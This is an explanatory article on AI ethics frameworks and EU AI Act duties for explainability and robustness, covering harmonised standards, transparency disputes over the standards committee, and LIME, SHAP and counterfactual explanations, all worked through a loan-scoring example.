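# AI ethics and governance frameworks and technical work on explainability and robustness

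## What do AI ethics frameworks ask of AI systems?

An AI ethics framework is a document in which a government, company, professional body or campaign group sets out how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Most are principles-based frameworks, which name general values such as fairness, transparency or safety but leave open how to achieve them. Two recurring demands directly concern how the technology works. People should be able to find out why a system produced a given output, and the system should keep performing well when conditions change or someone tries to fool it. Computer scientists study these two properties, explainability and robustness, using their own definitions and tests. A bank, hospital or welfare office that wants to follow the principles has to combine the frameworks with this technical research.

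### How the frameworks arose

Most of the early frameworks appeared within about three years. Jessica Fjeld, who led a survey of them at Harvard, recalled in the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020) that in early 2018 she seemed to hear of a new framework every other day. She noticed recurring vocabulary but could not tell how similar the documents were.

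Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) of ETH Zurich, in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 AI ethics documents, 88% of which dated from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, and no African or South American country had issued one independently of an international body. Part of that skew may come from the search, which included only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, as the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* notes.

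Jobin and her co-authors coded the 84 documents by hand and sorted the codes into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (the duty to do no harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them. Issuers that named the same principle also differed considerably on what it meant, why it mattered, whom it concerned and how to carry it out.

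Fjeld and her colleagues compared 36 documents and found eight themes. *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Lu and colleagues, 2022) lists them as fairness and non-discrimination, transparency and explainability, safety and security, privacy, accountability, human control of technology, professional responsibility, and the promotion of human values.

Three frameworks matter more than the rest for what follows, because lawmakers and companies have built on them. The first to appear came from an expert group that the European Commission had appointed, with ethicists, lawyers, machine learning researchers and trade unionists among its members. It presented its guidelines on 8 April 2019, after a consultation on the draft had drawn more than 500 comments. In the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and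 it meets seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

In July 2020 the group added ALTAI, a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers. Stix (2021) reports in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the group first tested a draft, partly through 50 interviews with companies, each lasting a day. Stix also records complaints that industry had too much influence on the guidelines, but she found that the seven requirements formed the basis of the legal duties the Commission later proposed for high-risk systems. Few other sets of principles, she found, had influenced policy so clearly. As of July 2026 the Commission listed no later version of the guidelines or the checklist.

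Six weeks later, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy states, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has five principles for AI and five recommendations for national policy. It is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to follow it. The OECD rewrote the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the principles in May 2024, mainly to deal with generative AI, misuse and systems that people need to be able to override or shut down. The Recommendation then had 47 adherents, including the EU (OECD, 2024), and the 2024 wording is still current in 2026. According to the OECD, the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of an AI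 system in their own rules or guidance.

In the United States the main reference is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, published in January 2023. It too is voluntary. NIST wrote it for organisations that already manage other kinds of risk, and divided the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST added a companion document on generative AI in July 2024. A year later, in its AI Action Plan, the White House called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. It also called for more research on interpretability and robustness, so those two goals have survived a sharp change of politics.

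The most recent European contribution is a joint statement of 16 November 2026 by two bodies that advise the European Commission, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they argue that traditional guard rails no longer suffice. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) lists their four recommendations, which are to keep the rules strong, to let AI develop and spread only as fast as the danger allows, to give Europe its own means of evaluating models, and to organise safety work so that people keep learning from failures. The advisers want stronger testing and human oversight wherever a deployment is high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. Their abstract emphasises testing, with much about evaluation and incident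 reporting but no mention of explaining individual outputs, which may simply reflect their concern with very capable systems.

### Where explainability and robustness appear, and why

The two properties do not have the same standing in these texts.

| Framework or survey | Explainability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | One of several codes under transparency | No code of its own; safety and security fall under non-maleficence |
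| Fjeld and colleagues, 36 documents | Part of the theme "transparency and explainability" | No theme of its own; the nearest is "safety and security" |
| EU guidelines | Part of the transparency requirement | Part of "technical robustness and safety" |
| OECD principles | Principle 1.3, with transparency | Principle 1.4, with security and safety |
| NIST framework | "Explainable and interpretable" | Within "valid and reliable"; resistance to attack is under "secure and resilient" |

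The first row shows why the best-known number in the field needs careful interpretation. Jobin's team grouped explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure under one heading. The 73 documents can therefore include both a company's promise to disclose that it uses AI and a promise to explain each decision, so the total doesn't show how many issuers wanted explanations.

A later survey, *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022), treated explainability and robustness as separate terms. It searched 100 documents and websites for keywords and found 521 occurrences across 29 countries. Explainability, safety and security were among the eleven principles that most countries shared, but robustness was not. A keyword count will miss a government that wants robustness but calls it reliability, so the result is better evidence of which words are popular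 than of what people want.

One of several reasons issuers give for explainability is that people need it to contest a decision. Under the OECD's principle 1.3, people whom a system has adversely affected should receive information that enables them to challenge its output. The EU experts likewise wrote, in a passage on explicability, that without such information "a decision cannot be duly contested". They conceded that an explanation is not always possible, and that developers may then have to offer other measures, such as traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do. Similarly, the OECD says developers should provide plain information on the factors behind an output only "where feasible and useful".

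Transparency also supports oversight. A person who supervises a system must know its capabilities and limits to overrule it sensibly, and the EU guidelines tie human agency to informed decisions. The most common reason for transparency in the documents that Jobin and colleagues read was that it would reduce harm and improve AI. Some issuers mentioned legal needs or trust, and a few mentioned democracy. To increase transparency, data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits, while the private sector proposed most of the technical solutions.

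Not everyone accepted that people need to understand a system. One guideline in the same survey proposed making sure that AI meets public expectations instead. An engineer whom Sanderson and colleagues interviewed at Australia's national science agency called explainability "just a temporary thing until people know it works". He has a point if explanations are meant to build confidence in a system's performance, since a long record of good results might do that better. His argument is weak if they are meant to help people contest decisions, because someone whom a system has turned down needs to know the grounds, however well the system performs on average.

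Robustness has essentially one purpose in these frameworks, which is to prevent harm. The EU experts wanted systems to be accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong, so that unintentional harm is also minimised. Under the OECD's principle 1.4, a system should function appropriately and without unreasonable risk in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and "other adverse conditions". The principle doesn't specify how adverse the conditions may be or how much loss of performance is still appropriate.

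### The terms, applied to a loan

The frameworks use these words loosely, so an example may make them clearer. In this example, a bank uses a model to score applicants for personal loans. The model estimates each applicant's chance of defaulting from about twenty facts, including income, existing debt, missed payments, years in the current job and postcode. Engineers trained it on the records of past borrowers. The average estimate is 6%, and the bank refuses anyone above 10%. One applicant scores 14%, so the bank refuses the loan.

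**Transparency** means disclosing information about a system, its data, its limits and its use. The bank is transparent if it tells applicants that a model scores them, which records the model was trained on and for which groups it performs poorly, even if the bank never explains the refusal.

**Explainability** is the degree to which a person can get the reasons for a system's output in a form they can use. That form depends on who is asking. For example, a loan applicant wants to know what to correct or dispute, while the loan officer wants to know whether to overrule the system's score.

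**Interpretability** is the degree to which people can understand a model's internal workings. If the bank used a short table that deducted points for each missed payment, anyone could redo the sum, but nobody can meaningfully do that with a neural network that has millions of adjustable numbers. NIST uses the term differently, for what an output means in the context of the system's purpose.

A **post-hoc explanation** comes from a separate method applied to a model after training. One common type, feature attribution, assigns each input a contribution to the output. For the refused applicant, it might start from the average of 6%, add 5 percentage points for missed payments and 4 for debt, and subtract 1 for income to reach 14%.

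**Faithfulness** is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. The sum above is correct, but it could still misrepresent the model. Suppose the model relied heavily on the postcode, and the method attributed that influence to debt and missed payments because people in the district tend to have more of both. The applicant might then pay down her debt to little effect, and no one would think to ask about the postcode.

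**Robustness** is how well a system's performance holds up under a stated kind of change in its inputs or surroundings. A claim that the bank's model is robust is incomplete unless it states the kind of change, because the model might perform well despite typing errors in the income field but badly in a recession.

**Distribution shift** is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. If a lending model was trained on borrowers who had low interest rates and today's applicants face high ones, a debt that used to be manageable may no longer be, and the model will underestimate defaults even without any tampering.

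An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has slightly altered on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. For example, an applicant who is likely to default might split one debt between two accounts and see his estimated risk of default fall from 14% to 9%, even though he owes the same amount. Engineers can add such inputs to the training data so that the model learns to resist them, which is called adversarial training.

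### From principle to evidence

Several pieces of work lie between a value in a framework and a fact about the bank's model, and different people do them.

| Step | Explaining the refusal | Keeping the scores reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | People can understand and challenge outputs that affect them | Systems function appropriately in adverse conditions |
| Duty | The bank must give refused applicants the main reasons | The developer must keep the model accurate throughout its use |
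| Standard | An agreed way to identify the main reasons, with a minimum level of faithfulness | A list of changes to try, with the largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
| Test | Engineers change the factors that the explanation names and see whether the score moves as it should | Engineers run the model on applications from a past recession and on altered forms |
| Evidence | Results that a supervisor or court can inspect | Results from before release and from regular checks in use |

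Ethicists and governments write most of the principles. Legislators set legal duties, as in the EU AI Act, which classifies credit scoring as high-risk. Committees of technical experts draft standards, and engineers or auditors run the tests. When a bank uses a credit-scoring system, someone outside the bank should be able to read the evidence from those tests.

As of 2022, efforts to put AI principles into practice were uneven. Tidjon and Khomh classified 121 of them and found 28 pieces of software, 26 guidelines, 20 laws or regulations and 16 assessment methods, but only 8 standards. Their sample came from 14 countries, so the proportions are rough. Sanderson and colleagues noted a lack of empirically proven methods for turning principles into practice, and the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt had argued in 2019 that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI.

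Even a complete chain may lose part of the original requirement, because each step is narrower than the one before. A right to understand and challenge a decision becomes a duty to state the main reasons, and then perhaps a list of four factors with a number beside each. The refused applicant could receive a list that meets the standard and still not know how to contest the refusal.

Either a test or a duty to act on its results can be missing. With ALTAI, developers answer questions about their own systems, and no standard sets a pass mark, so a completed questionnaire can be treated as evidence even when nobody has run a test. In other cases, a laboratory may show that small changes to a form reverse the bank's decisions, but in a country where the bank isn't required to do anything about it.

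## How does an ethical principle become a legal duty and a test?

The EU AI Act is the fullest example of lawmakers turning ethical principles into binding technical duties. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies most of those duties to high-risk systems. Some high-risk systems are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are used for purposes listed in Annex III, including employment, education, law enforcement and, as the National Law Review notes, credit assessment. In the loan example, the bank that uses the model is the deployer. The provider is whoever developed it, which could be a software company or the bank itself.

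### What the Act requires, and of whom

Explainability and robustness become legal duties for the bank mainly through Articles 11, 13, 14, 15 and 86 of the AI Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke gives their current text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the latest changes marked.

Article 15 requires providers to design high-risk systems that reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and that perform consistently throughout their life. A system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, both within it and in its surroundings. It must also withstand outsiders who try to manipulate it, for instance with adversarial examples or tampered training data. Article 15 applies if the bank's model becomes less accurate when applicants mistype their income, but it sets no numerical limit on the loss of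 accuracy. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

Under Article 13, the provider must make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also write instructions that state the accuracy and robustness found in testing, the known conditions that could affect them and, "where applicable", what the system can do to help explain its outputs. That qualification arguably permits a system that offers no explanations. Article 13 serves deployers such as the bank's staff and gives refused applicants no rights.

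Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, supervisors must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to trust a machine too much. The article doesn't mention explainability, but it is hard to satisfy without some. For example, a loan officer who sees a 14% risk of default and no reasons has little basis for overruling the estimate.

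Before release, the provider must also prepare technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, and then keep it up to date (Article 11). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lets somewhat larger companies use a simplified documentation form previously open only to small and medium-sized ones. It did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 or 15.

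Only Article 86 gives a right to the person affected by a decision. An applicant whom the bank has refused on the basis of the model's output can obtain "clear and meaningful" explanations of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the applicant must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

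The Act does not define "clear", "meaningful" or "main elements". The bank might write that an automated score weighed heavily in its refusal, and that debt and missed payments were the main factors. That may satisfy the Act, or the applicant may also have a right to know the 14% score, the 10% cut-off and the weight of each factor. A recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret EU law, adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The recital preserves some of the original principle but leaves open how much detail people need.

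Nobody outside the provider has to check the loan model before release. For most Annex III systems, the provider alone carries out the conformity assessment, the formal check against the Act's requirements. The European Parliament and Council note in a recital that biometric systems are currently the only listed systems that can involve a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has authorised. Public authorities can inspect the bank's model later and would probably start from the provider's own documentation.

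### How a standard acquires legal force

Since 1985, EU legislators have written only the "essential requirements" for products and left the detail to European standards bodies. The European Commission set out the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission sends a request to recognised standards bodies. For AI these are CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies.
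2. Their joint committee on AI, known as JTC 21, drafts the standards. Outsiders can comment on the drafts during a public enquiry.
3. The Commission assesses whether each finished standard satisfies the legal requirements that it covers.
4. If so, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

From then on, if a provider follows the harmonised standard, authorities presume that its system meets the duties the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider that does not use it must show by other means that, for example, its system's robustness is appropriate. Most companies will probably prefer the presumption, so the committee's choices could largely determine what "appropriate" means in practice.

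The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks for standards on ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Where applicable, the standards should include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". The list has a separate item for robustness but none for explainability, to which the closest items are transparency and human oversight.

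The request covers only Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43, so it also leaves out Article 86. CEN and CENELEC therefore have no mandate to define what counts as a clear and meaningful explanation for a refused applicant, and supervisors and courts will have to decide.

### Late standards and a late law

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. After they missed it, the June 2025 request set a new deadline of 31 August, less than ten weeks away, and they missed that too. Tristan Marcelin records both missed deadlines in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline he updated on 21 October 2026. By that date only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management.

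Most of the others were still in development when Luxembourg's standards authorities issued Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) in July. Its list of major projects did not include accuracy or robustness. Work on both formally began on 4 August 2026, according to the project records in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, Germany's national standards body.

| Subject | Number | State | Source |
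|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Harmonised standard since October 2026 | European Parliament Research |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft issued September 2026 | DIN |
| Accuracy | EN 18229-4 (planned) | Project opened August 2026 | DIN |
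| Robustness | EN 18229-5 (planned) | Project opened August 2026 | DIN |

Some of the technical discussion may predate the robustness project's formal opening, since the Commission first asked for a robustness standard in 2023. Still, the June 2025 request expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven months after the project began.

EN 18286, the first standard to gain legal force, covers how a provider runs its organisation. No standard for measuring a system has reached that stage. EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires providers to have written procedures for design, testing, data management and similar work. A quality-management standard can require a software company to test the loan model before each release and file the results, but the pass mark has to come from another source.

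A plausible reason for this order is that companies have used quality-management standards such as ISO 9001 for decades, and the procedures are much the same in a bank as in a hospital, whereas acceptable robustness depends on what a system does. One of the Commission's criteria for harmonised standards is that they set requirements for the product, not for the company behind it. EN 18286 is an understandable exception because the duty in Article 17 concerns the company. For now, a provider can obtain the presumption of conformity for its procedures but not for any measured property of its system.

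Portail Qualité lists international technical standards on both properties: a published ISO/IEC series on the robustness of neural networks and a 2025 specification on explainability and interpretability. None of them gives a presumption of conformity under the Act. The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI, as a way to meet Article 17, but judged it unsuitable because its understanding of risk and its overall objective differed fundamentally from the Act's.

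Providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, also lack harmonised standards. Marcelin reports that the Commission had not requested any as of October 2026. The Commission points these companies to a code of practice, which does not carry a presumption of conformity.

The missing standards helped delay the law's high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In Regulation 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the loan model, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Their main reasons were delays in producing standards and alternative guidance and in setting up national authorities to supervise the rules. They argued that keeping the old date would have raised the cost of compliance too much.

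Sources differ on when this amendment passed. Marcelin gives 29 May 2026, but the regulation itself is dated 8 July. According to a footnote in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council made its decision on 29 June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

A clarification of the transitional rules may matter as much as the new dates. A provider that has lawfully placed one unit of a system on the market before the duties apply can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. A lending model on the market in November 2027 could therefore remain outside the rules for years, and its provider would have a reason not to change the design, even if a change in the economy called for a better one.

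It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and Articles 11 to 15. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet, so a refused applicant may not be able to rely on the right before December 2027.

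### Vague words, heavy demands and closed meetings

Critics often say the EU AI Act is too vague to follow. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* that organisations often struggle to turn its abstract obligations into controls, tests and documents. They found that efforts were fragmented across companies and member states because there was no shared interpretation. For example, two providers could test similar loan models under quite different conditions and each believe its model had an appropriate level of robustness.

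Others object that the Act demands too much. Taken literally, a duty to be "as resilient as possible" has no limit, since an engineer can nearly always add another backup. The Act softens this duty by requiring providers to take account of a system's purpose and the state of the art. Still, the European Parliament and Council acknowledged in 2026 that compliance had been more burdensome than expected. They extended simplified quality management from the smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones, and accepted compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as proof of the cybersecurity that Article 15 requires.

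These changes reduce duplication and paperwork, but they still don't define "appropriate." Much of the burden may come from that vagueness, because a company that doesn't know what is enough has to pay for legal advice and extra documentation. A good robustness standard could reduce both the vagueness and the burden.

The main defence of the Act's wording is that a general law has to leave detail to standards. The same articles apply to loan scoring, recruitment software and AI in medical devices, and no single robustness figure would suit them all. Any figure written into the Act in 2024 could also have been outdated before the duties took effect. The Commission adds that harmonised standards reflect current technical knowledge and a consensus between industry and society.

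This argument is convincing for questions of measurement, such as how to simulate typing errors in an application form, but weaker for questions of value. Engineers know how to measure a fall in accuracy, but they have no special authority to decide how many creditworthy people a bank may wrongly refuse during a recession. The Commission can decline to cite a standard that fails to meet the law's requirements, but it says it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets them.

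Who sits on the committees therefore matters, and outsiders have had difficulty finding out. In December 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the Commission why JTC 21 published neither minutes nor a list of participants. The European Commission replied in *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle of standardisation and that all participants must respect a code of conduct. But the code bars participants from disclosing who took part or who those people work for, unless they have consent or the official minutes contain the information.

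The campaign group complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. According to the Ombudsman's letter opening her inquiry, the group argued that the Commission had failed to ensure a balance of interests and that big technology companies prevailed on the committee.

The Commission disagreed, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It also noted that a group representing small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and added that industry experts have knowledge the work needs.

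The questionnaire does not settle the dispute. The Commission has no official statistics, and the committee's membership list omits employers. An "independent" could be a consultant with corporate clients, so the complainants wanted consultants to name their clients. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, since a large company can pay staff to attend every meeting. The Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process make it hard for civil society groups to contribute.

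In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission argues that the ruling applies only after a standard is cited in the Official Journal, and that drafts and minutes can stay confidential. On that view, people can comment during the public enquiry but cannot find out who proposed a particular threshold or what the alternatives were.

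In a letter of April 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies (Anjinho, 2026). In her decision of 25 November, she found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged it to press those bodies for greater transparency and suggested ways to do so.

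She repeated the request publicly on 27 November, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her decision clears the Commission of administrative wrongdoing, but it does not show that JTC 21 is balanced. Nobody outside the committee can check its balance while the experts' affiliations are secret.

### One attempt to fill the gap

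Until the standards arrive, providers need another way to turn the Act's duties into tests. Buscemi and colleagues have proposed one in detail. They grouped the duties under the seven requirements in the EU experts' 2019 ethics guidelines and added four requirements of their own: quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They then divided these eleven requirements into smaller ones and gave each at least one way to verify it, drawn from existing standards, audit manuals, EU law and research papers.

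They call a method a control if it concerns procedures, documents or safeguards, and a test if it measures how the system behaves. Applied to the loan model, some of their methods look like this:

| Article | Method | What an assessor looks for | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Stress testing | Trials under extreme loads or in unusual cases | How severe a recession to simulate |
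| 15 | Drift detection | A way to notice changes in incoming data and evaluate the system under them | How large a change should lead to retraining |
| 15 | Red teaming | Deliberate attempts to find weaknesses | How much time and knowledge the attackers get |
| 15 | Calibration | Agreement between the model's confidence and its actual performance | How far predicted and actual default rates may differ |
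| 13 | Local explanation | Understandable reasons for single outputs, from a recognised technique such as feature attribution | Which technique to use, and how faithful it must be |
| 14 | Manual override | A person's ability to take control at any time | Whether loan officers use it when they should |

The researchers tried the mapping on a system that the Swedish vehicle manufacturer Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on its vehicles' internal networks. Engineers can override the system's decisions, and explanation methods help them see why it flagged particular network traffic. This suggests that people can apply the mapping to a real product, but one case doesn't show that two assessors would reach the same verdict on the same system.

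Of the 66 methods in the mapping, 13 are tests and 53 are controls. The number of methods doesn't measure their importance. Technical robustness has the highest share of tests, with five out of seven methods, compared with two out of eight for transparency. All seven methods for human oversight are controls. Many of the tests check only whether someone has carried out a trial, not whether the system passed. For example, an assessor can record that the provider stress-tested the loan model even if the model performed badly.

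None of the methods includes a passing score. Suppose the model correctly predicts repayment or default for 90 in 100 past borrowers, but for only 80 in 100 during a simulated recession. The mapping gives the provider a reason to run the simulation and a place to record the result, but someone still has to decide whether 80 in 100 is appropriate. Buscemi and colleagues describe the mapping as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, and say the requirements could be divided differently depending on the sector and the risk. Whether explanations from feature attribution would satisfy the Act depends on how faithful they are.

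### The voluntary route in the United States

NIST's risk management framework addresses the same problem without legal duties. An organisation using it identifies the risks of a system in its context, chooses ways to measure them, and decides what to do about the results. NIST does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, so the organisation decides that itself. A bank could start testing its loan model without waiting for a committee to agree on a standard, and could revise its tests as it learned more. But the framework gives no authority the power to demand the results, and it gives refused applicants no right to an explanation. Using it would not establish compliance in Europe either because, as Buscemi and colleagues point out, its high-level guidance does not align with the specific obligations of EU law. A bank with customers in both the US and Europe could reuse many of the same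 tests, but in Europe it would still have to show that the results meet the Act's requirements.

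## Can explanation methods meet the duty to explain?

A bank has to know why its model refused an applicant before it can tell her. Unless the model is as simple as a table of points, engineers have to estimate the reasons with a post-hoc explanation method. With three common methods, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, engineers change the model's inputs and record how its output changes, without examining the calculations in between. Each method is used to answer a slightly different question, so the reasons an applicant receives can depend on the method.

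### How the methods work

Suppose a lender's model estimates the risk of default from only two facts, annual income and existing debt, and the lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 0.30. An applicant who earns €24,000 and owes €18,000 gets an estimate of 0.80.

**LIME**, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, approximates the model with a much simpler formula that only has to be right for people similar to this applicant. An engineer using it will:

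1. Create several thousand imaginary applicants by randomly changing her income and debt.
2. Run the model on each of them and record the estimated risk.
3. Give more weight to the imaginary applicants who resemble her most.
4. Fit a simple formula to the weighted results, such as risk = a + b × income + c × debt.
5. Report b and c as the influence of income and debt.

In symbols, if f is the model, g the simple formula and π(z) the weight of imaginary applicant z, LIME finds the g that minimizes the sum of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², usually with a penalty for using many features. The resulting formula depends on how the engineer generates the imaginary applicants and how quickly the weights fall with distance. It can also approximate the model poorly. If the model's estimate jumps once debt passes €15,000, a straight line through that region will assign the same effect to every €1,000 of debt.

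**SHAP**, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, borrows from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had worked out a fair way to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute different amounts depending on who else is playing. In SHAP the features are the players and the model's estimate is the winnings. For any group of features S, the engineer calculates v(S), the average estimate when the features in S have the applicant's own values and the rest have values from a comparison population. The credit for feature i is then:

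$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all n features, and S runs through every group of features that leaves out feature i. The square bracket is the change in the estimate when feature i joins the group. The fraction makes the sum an average over all the orders in which the features could join. The credits always add up to the difference between the applicant's estimate and the average estimate for the comparison population.

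Someone has to choose that population. The lender could compare the applicant with its recent borrowers, most of whom earn more than she does and owe little. Because she asked for a loan to consolidate her debts, it could also compare her with other people who applied for that kind of loan. Most of them earn more than she does too, but they owe nearly as much.

| Facts taken from the applicant | Rest taken from recent borrowers | Rest taken from consolidation applicants |
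|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Income only | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Debt only | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Income and debt | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Two features can be added in two orders, so each feature's credit is the average of two changes. Compared with recent borrowers, her income adds 0.10 if it comes first (from 0.20 to 0.30) and 0.40 if it comes second (from 0.40 to 0.80), for an average of 0.25. Her debt adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, for an average of 0.35. The credits sum to 0.60, the gap between 0.20 and 0.80, and debt is the main reason for the refusal because its credit is larger.

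When she is compared with consolidation applicants, income adds 0.20 or 0.25, for a credit of 0.225, and debt adds 0.05 or 0.10, for a credit of 0.075. Income is now the main reason, with three times the credit of debt. Neither the model nor the applicant has changed, and both calculations are correct. The first explains why she looks riskier than a typical borrower, and the second explains why she looks riskier than people who want the same loan. If the refusal letter gives only the main reason, she will either pay off debt or look for a better-paid job, depending on which comparison group was used, and she probably doesn't know that anyone chose one.

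The amount of calculation also grows quickly with the number of features. A model with twenty features has 1,048,576 possible groups of them, so software usually estimates the credits from a sample or uses shortcuts that work for particular types of model. Mixing one person's income with another's debts can also produce combinations that hardly exist, such as a student's income with a surgeon's mortgage. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, note that both LIME and SHAP are sensitive to assumptions about how features relate to each other.

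A **counterfactual explanation** describes a small change that would have led to a different decision. For example, the lender might tell the applicant that it would have approved her if she had owed €4,000, or if she had earned €60,000. To find one, the engineer searches for the input closest to hers that has an estimate of 0.30 or less. A program called DiCE looks for several such inputs that differ from each other, to give people a choice.

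Counterfactuals don't require a comparison population, but they require a definition of "close". Someone has to decide whether owing €1,000 less is as small a change as earning €1,000 more, and which facts a person can be expected to change. A counterfactual also doesn't show whether the 0.30 limit was reasonable or whether the model's estimate was correct.

### What refused applicants can demand

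The ethics frameworks called for explanations partly so that people could contest decisions. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) gave that purpose legal force in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The agency gave her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Viennese court that referred the case, this information suggested her credit was very good, contrary to the assessment that led to the refusal.

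The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data, in a concise and intelligible form. A company cannot satisfy this duty by providing a formula or describing every step of the calculation, and the complexity of its system does not excuse it from explaining. The Court added that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

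The word "actually" in effect makes faithfulness a legal requirement. A clear, well-written list of factors would breach the duty if the model had used other ones. It is less clear how the applicant would find out. An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the customer's value on each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The Court did not adopt the expert's proposal. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), emphasises that national law may not automatically rule out access when a trade secret is at stake. So authorities and judges will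 often have to check faithfulness, and they would need technical help to do it.

The ruling concerns solely automated decisions, although the Court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as one if the lender relies on it heavily. If a loan officer actually makes the decision, the applicant may have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act instead. The Court did not interpret that article, but its reading of "meaningful" in the GDPR is the most obvious guide to the same word in the AI Act.

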